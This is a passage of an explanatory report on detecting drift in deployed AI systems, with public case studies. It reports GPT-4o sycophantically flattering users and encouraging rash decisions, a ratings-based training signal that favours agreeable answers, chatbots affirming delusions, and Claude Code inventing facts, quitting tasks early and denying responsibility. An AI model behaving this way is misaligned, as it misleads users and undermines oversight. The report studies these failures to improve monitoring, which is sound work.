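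Simulation can catch some faults before customers see them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that batches of 100 simulated conversations at the bank Nubank ran in under ten minutes and exposed failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software to interpret them. Because the tool results were synthetic, Nubank still relies on live evaluation before deciding on a deployment.

### Ranking changes by severity

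Statistical significance measures the evidence for a change, not the harm it does. A single unauthorised refund will not be statistically significant, but it still needs attention.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a standard way to rank failures in aerospace, car manufacturing and medical devices. Engineers list the ways in which each part could fail and rate each failure, traditionally for its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Boston and colleagues adapt the method to the findings of AI monitors, and rate severity, probability and exposure, meaning how much of the system the failure affects and for how long. They take four severity levels from a US military safety standard. The table adds examples and alarm rules that would suit the support assistant:

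| Severity | Example | Alarm rule | Response in Boston and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Anyone who asks gets a refund | One confirmed case | Stop automated processing and escalate |
| Critical | Invented returns policy | Moderate evidence of any rise | Human review before anyone relies on the output |
| Marginal | Formatting error | Strong evidence of a rise of at least one point | Periodic sampling |
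| Negligible | Odd greeting | None | Automatic handling or no action |

*RADE* offers another way to set limits. If a failure has a defensible price, such as the cost of correcting a wrongful refund, the operator can weigh it against other costs. Failures without one, such as disclosing sensitive personal data, get a maximum rate that no saving can offset. That limit has to hold for each affected group of customers, not just on average. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the operator finds one case in 2,000 graded conversations. A harm this serious is worth investigating after one case, but the system may still be within the limit. A system failing at exactly the limit would produce at least one case in a sample of that size about 18% of the time, and two or more less than 2% of the time.

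Boston and colleagues tested their scheme on the auditing system, which had two known defects. It read every document as an invoice, and its cross-checking stage never received other documents to compare. The monitors produced 10,453 findings. The scheme sent the 243 critical findings to people and left the other 10,210, all marginal, to automated tracking, which cut the review load by a factor of 43.

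This is weaker evidence for the ranking than it sounds. Of the 243 critical findings, 220 came from the miscounted macOS files, leaving 23. Boston and colleagues had assigned severity levels to the monitors in advance, and the test did not use probability or exposure. It also did not measure whether the remaining findings would have been useful to people.

The invoice defect produced about 46 findings per run. All were rated marginal, so the scheme sent them to automated tracking, yet the defect helped to hide every error the researchers had planted in the accounts. The monitors gave indistinguishable results for 100 companies' accounts with and without a planted error. A defect can be critical even when each of its symptoms looks minor, so operators should group findings by probable cause and then rate the severity of each cause.

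### Choosing a response

The main options have different costs:

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back the release | Serious harm, with the old version still available | Loses the release's improvements |
| Restrict a scenario | Harm confined to one kind of request or action | Shifts work to staff or customers |
| Make a targeted fix | Known cause and affected group | Takes time and may break something else |
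| Accept the change | Harmless or beneficial on balance | Can become a habit |

Using the earlier weights, the support assistant's harm score was 430 in month one and 930 in month two. If the release caused the change, rolling it back would return the score to about 430. Requiring a person to approve every refund would lower the score to 330 if all the unauthorised actions were refunds and the approvers caught every one, because those actions account for 600 points. It would also keep the reduction in needless refusals. If approvers missed one in ten, the score would be 390. Combining the rollback with approvals would lower it to 230.

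The score doesn't include the work that approval creates for staff. With 100,000 conversations a month and refunds in 5% of them, staff would have to review 5,000 refunds each month. *RADE* warns that reviewers have limited attention and tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, so the miss rate may grow with the workload.

Rollback is often the best immediate response because it doesn't require a complete diagnosis. Anthropic rolled back one suspect change on Claude Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault on that model. Song recommends rolling back the whole manifest rather than one component, since an old prompt may not work with new tool definitions.

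A targeted fix changes the system only where it got worse. In the insurance example, Singh and colleagues compared retraining the model for everyone with adjusting it only for the affected group. The original model scored 69.2 for ranking people correctly, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Full retraining raised the score to 73.0 and the targeted fix raised it to 74.8, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the targeted fix may not be better overall. In a group that full retraining had harmed, the model scored 41.8 after retraining and 66.4 after the targeted fix. Both figures are uncertain by about 18 points, and the comparison favours the targeted fix because the researchers picked that group for how badly retraining had done there.

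A new line in the system prompt can affect every conversation, even when it looks like a targeted fix. Song gives a constructed example in which a prompt edit raises the overall pass rate from 91.0% to 93.5% but lets personal data through in 3 of 20 test cases. Song would accept a fix only if it improves at least one family of scenarios, makes none worse and causes no prohibited actions. Taken literally, this rule would reject many good fixes, because with 20 families at least one will usually look slightly worse by chance. Allowing a small increase in ordinary failures solves this, and the ban on prohibited actions can stay absolute. The probe set should then permanently include the cases that exposed the fault.

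Accepting a change is reasonable when someone has read the affected conversations, understands the cause and judges the new failure profile no worse than the old one. The operator then measures a new baseline, because comparisons with the old baseline would keep setting off the same alarm.

### Keeping one fixed reference

Resetting the baseline often can hide a slow decline. Suppose the operator tolerates a fall in accuracy of up to two points and resets the baseline every quarter. If accuracy falls by 1.5 points each quarter, no quarterly comparison will show a fall above the limit, but after two years the assistant will have lost 12 points. A comparison with the original baseline would show a fall of three points, which is above the limit, by the second quarter.

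*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this kind of decline "bio-creep" and simulates it for diagnostic software. Each proposed update made the software slightly worse at one of two tasks, detecting disease or ruling it out in healthy patients, and better at the other by half as much. A policy that compared each update only with the latest approved version consistently let the software deteriorate. Policies that required each update to be acceptable against all previously approved versions limited the decline.

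The support assistant's operator can use a recent baseline to catch sudden changes and a fixed reference to catch slow ones. Before adopting a new baseline, the operator compares it with the current baseline and the fixed reference, and records the reason for the change and how far behaviour has drifted in total since the start.

The fixed reference needs some maintenance. When a policy change makes stored answers wrong, the operator has to remove or correct those items for both the old and new versions. Song's rule is to rerun both versions whenever the test cases change. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the operator can regrade that model's saved responses to the questions that are still valid.

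## How public cases of drift were caught or missed

OpenAI has published a detailed account of one episode in which a deployed model got worse, and Anthropic has published two such accounts. A Princeton-led research group has documented another change from outside the company involved. In the three company cases, people noticed that something was wrong while the company's own tests looked normal. Where this section says which check would have shown a change sooner, that is an inference from the published details, unless the company later ran the check itself.

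### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was clear by Sunday that the behaviour was wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

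Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small share of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that this one felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave the evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

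The A/B test was probably weaker evidence than it looked, because the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI's A/B tests also measure. A model trained on those ratings will tend to score well on them whether its answers are right or just agreeable. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to make the model sycophantic.

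OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. Such a test would probably have caught the change before launch. OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same few hundred messages, in which a user says something false or proposes something rash, and had a grader record whether each reply agreed or objected. Users noticed the change within days, so it should have been large enough to show in a paired comparison of that size. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

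Users found the problem quickly partly because the update reached everyone at once. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An opt-in trial, which OpenAI now plans for some releases, would have exposed far fewer of them to the update.

### Claude's serving faults, August and September 2025

A change that affects few requests can last much longer. In August 2025, three faults appeared in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models:

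| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed or rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | From September 4 |
| Replies contained stray characters or obvious syntax errors | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| The software sometimes dropped the likeliest next token | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) |

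Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic says that it couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints spiked that day, but engineers didn't immediately connect the spike to the change. By September 9, Anthropic had posted a public notice, quoted in Willison (2025), about two of the faults. On September 12, 38 days after the routing fault began, Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes.

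Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics did not catch the faults, and neither did giving each release to a small group first. Anthropic says this happened because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer can still pass a test, and because the company had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also limit when engineers may read conversations that users haven't reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

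The fault was probably also hard to detect because it initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the wrong servers were, but if they doubled the failure rate from 10% to 20%, the overall rate would have risen to just 10.08%. An operator would need about 2.2 million graded requests from each period to detect that reliably. Even in the worst hour, on August 31, when 16% of requests were misrouted, it would have taken about 5,900. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would have taken about 200 requests on each. Running a probe set on every type of server, and reporting the results separately, is therefore the check most likely to have caught this fault early. Anthropic has promised continuous quality evaluations on its production systems, which could serve as this check if it splits the results by server.

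The routing was also "sticky", so a conversation sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and some were affected much more than others, so users' reports contradicted one another. Failure rates per user would probably have shown a cluster of badly affected people that was not visible in the rate per request.

The stray characters should have been the easiest fault to catch, because a program can count how many English questions get replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. That count would probably have revealed the fault within hours. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

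The dropped tokens were much harder to find. To save time, the software used an approximate search for the most probable next tokens, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations the search returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 hid this fault until August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because engineers believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Afterwards the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so a single rerun of a prompt that a user had complained about proved little. Engineers might have caught the fault by sending the live servers prompts whose next token is almost certain, such as a count to 20 that stops at 19, and recording how often the model returned anything else. They would have had to do this under normal load because the fault depended on how the server grouped requests.

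### ChatGPT-5 through the API, August to October 2025

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found a change that no company had described to them. They were studying how chatbots treat people who show signs of delusion or conspiratorial thinking, using the method of an existing benchmark, SpiralBench. A language model plays a trusting, suggestible user in a 20-turn conversation with the chatbot. A grader marks each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. The grader also rates the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

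SpiralBench tested ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's API in mid-August 2025, shortly after launch, and Kirgis and colleagues tested the same endpoint in early October. On the 14 opening prompts shared by both tests, an AI grader scored about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August. In October, the balance was reversed by a similar factor. GPT-4o, tested in the same way, behaved about the same on both dates.

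This comparison has only two dates, like the study of GPT-4 and prime numbers, and different teams ran the two tests. It can show that the August results no longer described what a developer would get in October, but not when the change happened, whether it was sudden, or whether OpenAI intended it. Differences between the teams' settings could also explain part of the gap. The stable GPT-4o results are some evidence against this, because a stricter grader or a more suggestible simulated user would probably have moved both models' scores. But GPT-4o is an imperfect control because it showed almost no helpful behaviour through the API, which left little room for a decrease.

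The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. The ten-to-one figures come from an AI grader, GPT-5. Student assistants also graded the October conversations and put helpful behaviour ahead by a factor of only 2.6. Nobody ran the August test twice to measure its noise, though chance alone is unlikely to reverse a tenfold difference.

Running the same 14 conversations every month would probably have dated the change to within a few weeks. The endpoint's name, which ends in "latest", should also have been a warning. OpenAI describes it as pointing to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so anyone who builds on it accepts that the model may change without notice. A dated version is safer where the provider offers one.

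The evidence from Kirgis and colleagues supports dating every result and repeating the test. They go too far in concluding that testing AI models for safety is "practically for naught" if behaviour can change this much under the same model name, because their GPT-4o results stayed stable over the same two months.

They also ran the 14 conversations by hand in the ChatGPT website, and found that the API was a poor guide to what users meet there. These are the human graders' average scores per turn:

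| | Harmful behaviour | Helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, website | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| ChatGPT-5, website | 2.26 | 3.22 |

The website can add its own system prompt, filters and tools. A monitor that uses only the API could therefore miss a change that affects every website user, or flag a change that doesn't affect the website.

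One result from the website shows how an average can hide a difference in timing. GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, with scores of 0.81 and 0.85. GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, peaking at turn 4 and tapering off as the user became more deluded, while ChatGPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, peaking near the end. Counting these suggestions separately for early and late turns would catch a switch from one pattern to the other.

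### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic faced another run of complaints in spring 2026, this time about its coding assistant, Claude Code. Anthropic traced them to three changes in the product around the model:

| Change | In effect | Who met it |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 (34 days) | Users who kept the default |
| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 (15 days) | Users who resumed a session after an hour's break |
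| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 (4 days) | Users of three recent models |

Anthropic began investigating reports of the problem in early March, but at first neither its staff's use of Claude Code nor its evaluations reproduced it. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) covered the complaints on April 14, and Anthropic published its explanation on April 23. None of the three changes affected the API, so a customer testing the models there, for instance by tracking log probabilities, would not have detected them.

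Anthropic knew from its tests that lower reasoning effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and it told users about the change in a dialog box. But a small average decline could include a large one on some tasks, and Fortune (2026) quotes an AI executive at the chip company AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Splitting the internal results by task length and difficulty would probably have shown which users would get much worse results. The dialog box also didn't reach everyone. One developer wrote online that he learned of the new default only after the output "nosedived", and he lost perhaps a day of work.

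The bug came from a change meant to save money. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, so that the servers had less text to process. Instead it deleted reasoning on every later turn, and Claude kept working without a record of why it had made earlier choices. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's staff had not caught the bug, and finding the cause took more than a week.

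Two checks would probably have found the bug sooner. A test could resume an idle session, continue for several turns and ask Claude to explain an edit from before the break. An operator could also watch how often the servers have to reprocess text they would normally reuse. The bug made this happen constantly, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. This second check requires no judgement about code quality, and it would have pointed towards resumed sessions. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With access to the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

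A new instruction from Anthropic limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After the complaints, Anthropic tested the prompt line by line on a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It immediately withdrew the instruction.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. If the score fell from 80% to 77%, and results on the same task had a correlation of 0.5 between the two prompts, an evaluation would need about 1,500 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Many sets of coding tasks are smaller than that. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the evaluation or its margin of error. It also singled out this result from a broader set, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller than 3%. Users' complaints can't confirm the figure, because most of them came before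 the word limits.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, release riskier changes gradually, and have more staff use the exact version customers get. InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who found it deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark results with an older one, and who asked Anthropic to at least announce such changes. Other users complained that Claude Code was passing more work to Haiku, a cheaper model. Anthropic didn't address this in its explanation. A log of which model handled each subtask would show whether this was happening.

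### A user's record of changed habits

In early April, before Anthropic had explained anything, a user posted a statistical analysis of the decline on Claude Code's public issue tracker. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* connects the account to Stella Laurenzo of AMD. The analysis also appears under another developer's name, as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude itself wrote it, from 6,852 session files covering January 30 to April 1. It contains 234,760 tool calls, and it measures how Claude worked rather than whether the code was right:

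| | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to March 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files that Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These are good signals to monitor because a program can count them in every session and they suggest what is going wrong. For example, a model that edits a file without reading it is likely to break something nearby.

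However, the dates don't fit Anthropic's explanation very well. Reads per edit had fallen to 2.8 by the week of February 16, more than two weeks before Anthropic reduced reasoning effort. The three changes Anthropic lists can't have caused that part of the decline, which was most of it.

According to the analysis, the cause was a reduction in Claude's reasoning, linked to a setting that hid the reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the setting changed only the display. The analysis's own figures support him on this point, because the estimated typical length of Claude's reasoning had already fallen by 67% in late February, before the hiding began in March. Cherny also pointed to the cut in default effort, which came too late to explain the February drop, and to adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason and became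 the default on February 9 with the launch of Opus 4.6.

Adaptive thinking fits the timing better, and there is some direct evidence that it caused failures. In a separate exchange, bcherny read five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all requested high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number or a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Five transcripts are too few to show how common this was, but they do show that an operator needs to record how much reasoning the model did on each turn, as well as the effort setting.

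The user's own work also changed in early March, when the number of simultaneous sessions rose from 1–3 to 5–10 or more, spread over ten projects. There is also little baseline data. Most of the January logs were lost, and judging from the percentages, the first two weeks contained only about 1,200 edits, compared with roughly 14,000 to 15,000 in each later period. Reads per edit were already falling within the baseline, from 21.8 in the first week to 5.2 in the third. Some of this fall may have been normal, because a new project requires more reading than a familiar one.

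The user wrote a script to catch Claude when it tried to stop early or deny responsibility for a problem, and the script fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. This is the most striking result in the analysis but also the least reliable, because the user built the script in response to those incidents and added each phrase after seeing Claude use it. Unless someone also ran the finished script on the older sessions, the zero is weak evidence that Claude behaved differently before March 8. The breakdown by type of incident also adds up to 149, and the daily counts to 176, rather than 173.

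A stronger audit would have run the same few dozen coding tasks every week, with the same project files and instructions, and counted reads, edits and interruptions. It would probably have shown a real change in February, and would have shown whether the change came from Claude or from the work it was given.

### How common silent failures are

Bajaj's figure of 53% comes from a catalogue of 50 incidents. Fourteen are composites that Bajaj constructed from anonymised patterns in companies, and readers can check the other 36. The 53% is 19 of those 36. Even if the 36 were a random sample, the margin of error would put the true share anywhere from about 37% to 68%.

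The public cases of drift come from court documents, regulators' files, academic papers and companies' own reports, so they aren't a random sample. Failures usually reach these sources only after doing harm. A fault that an alarm catches in ten minutes rarely ends up in court, which makes silent failures look more common than they are. Failures that nobody ever discovers are missing from the sources, which makes silent failures look less common, and there is no way to tell which bias is larger. Some cases also come from outside modern AI, such as that of the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999.

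The labels are debatable as well. Bajaj calls an incident silent if it came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks to months later. By that definition Claude's routing fault was silent, while GPT-4o's sycophancy, which OpenAI recognised within three days, was not. But the catalogue's example of a silent change in GPT-4 took only about a week (168 hours) to detect. Failures of the evaluation system, a tenth of the catalogue, count as silent by definition. In the abstract, failures in operating procedures are also silent by definition, but the paper's table lists them as delayed. Bajaj discloses that the second person who labelled incidents, as a check for agreement, was Pandey, whose work the paper cites in support of its argument.

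The catalogue is more useful for its distinction between two kinds of blind spot: those where no available signal could have revealed the failure, and those where a suitable check was possible but nobody had set it up. Bajaj puts most of the catalogue's cases of model drift in the second group. The company cases above also belong there, since OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, and Anthropic could have compared its servers or resumed an idle session.

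### What operators lack, and what the law requires

Rao and colleagues found some reasons why such checks are missing. They held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Their report records what participants said but doesn't estimate how many organisations have each problem.

Anthropic's experience shows why participants asked about baselines and review thresholds. In both of its cases, the company received complaints early but couldn't tell whether they were unusual. A sequential test on the number of complaints per thousand users might have raised an alarm within days, but only if the company had first measured how much that number normally varies. Complaints are also hard to interpret. One participant pointed out that pop-up surveys tend to get answers only from unhappy people, and press coverage can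 increase complaints about a system that hasn't changed.

Participants also lacked reliable correct answers to check live outputs against. One said that people ignore the uncertainty in their monitoring results altogether, which resembles Anthropic's trouble with noisy evaluations. Others didn't know what to do after finding an anomaly. Cost and a shortage of qualified staff were further obstacles.

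Customers also can't see what their provider has changed. Participants said that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. This limits what anyone can learn from public cases, because detailed accounts come from the few companies that choose to publish them. The lack of an account from another company isn't evidence that its models are stable or unstable.

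Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to follow a documented monitoring plan. They must collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. Under the version adopted in 2024, these duties would start on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for those built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the dates in force may have changed.

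An ordinary customer-support assistant would usually fall outside the high-risk category. For systems in that category, Article 72 doesn't specify a baseline, a list of failure modes or how large a change must be to call for a review.
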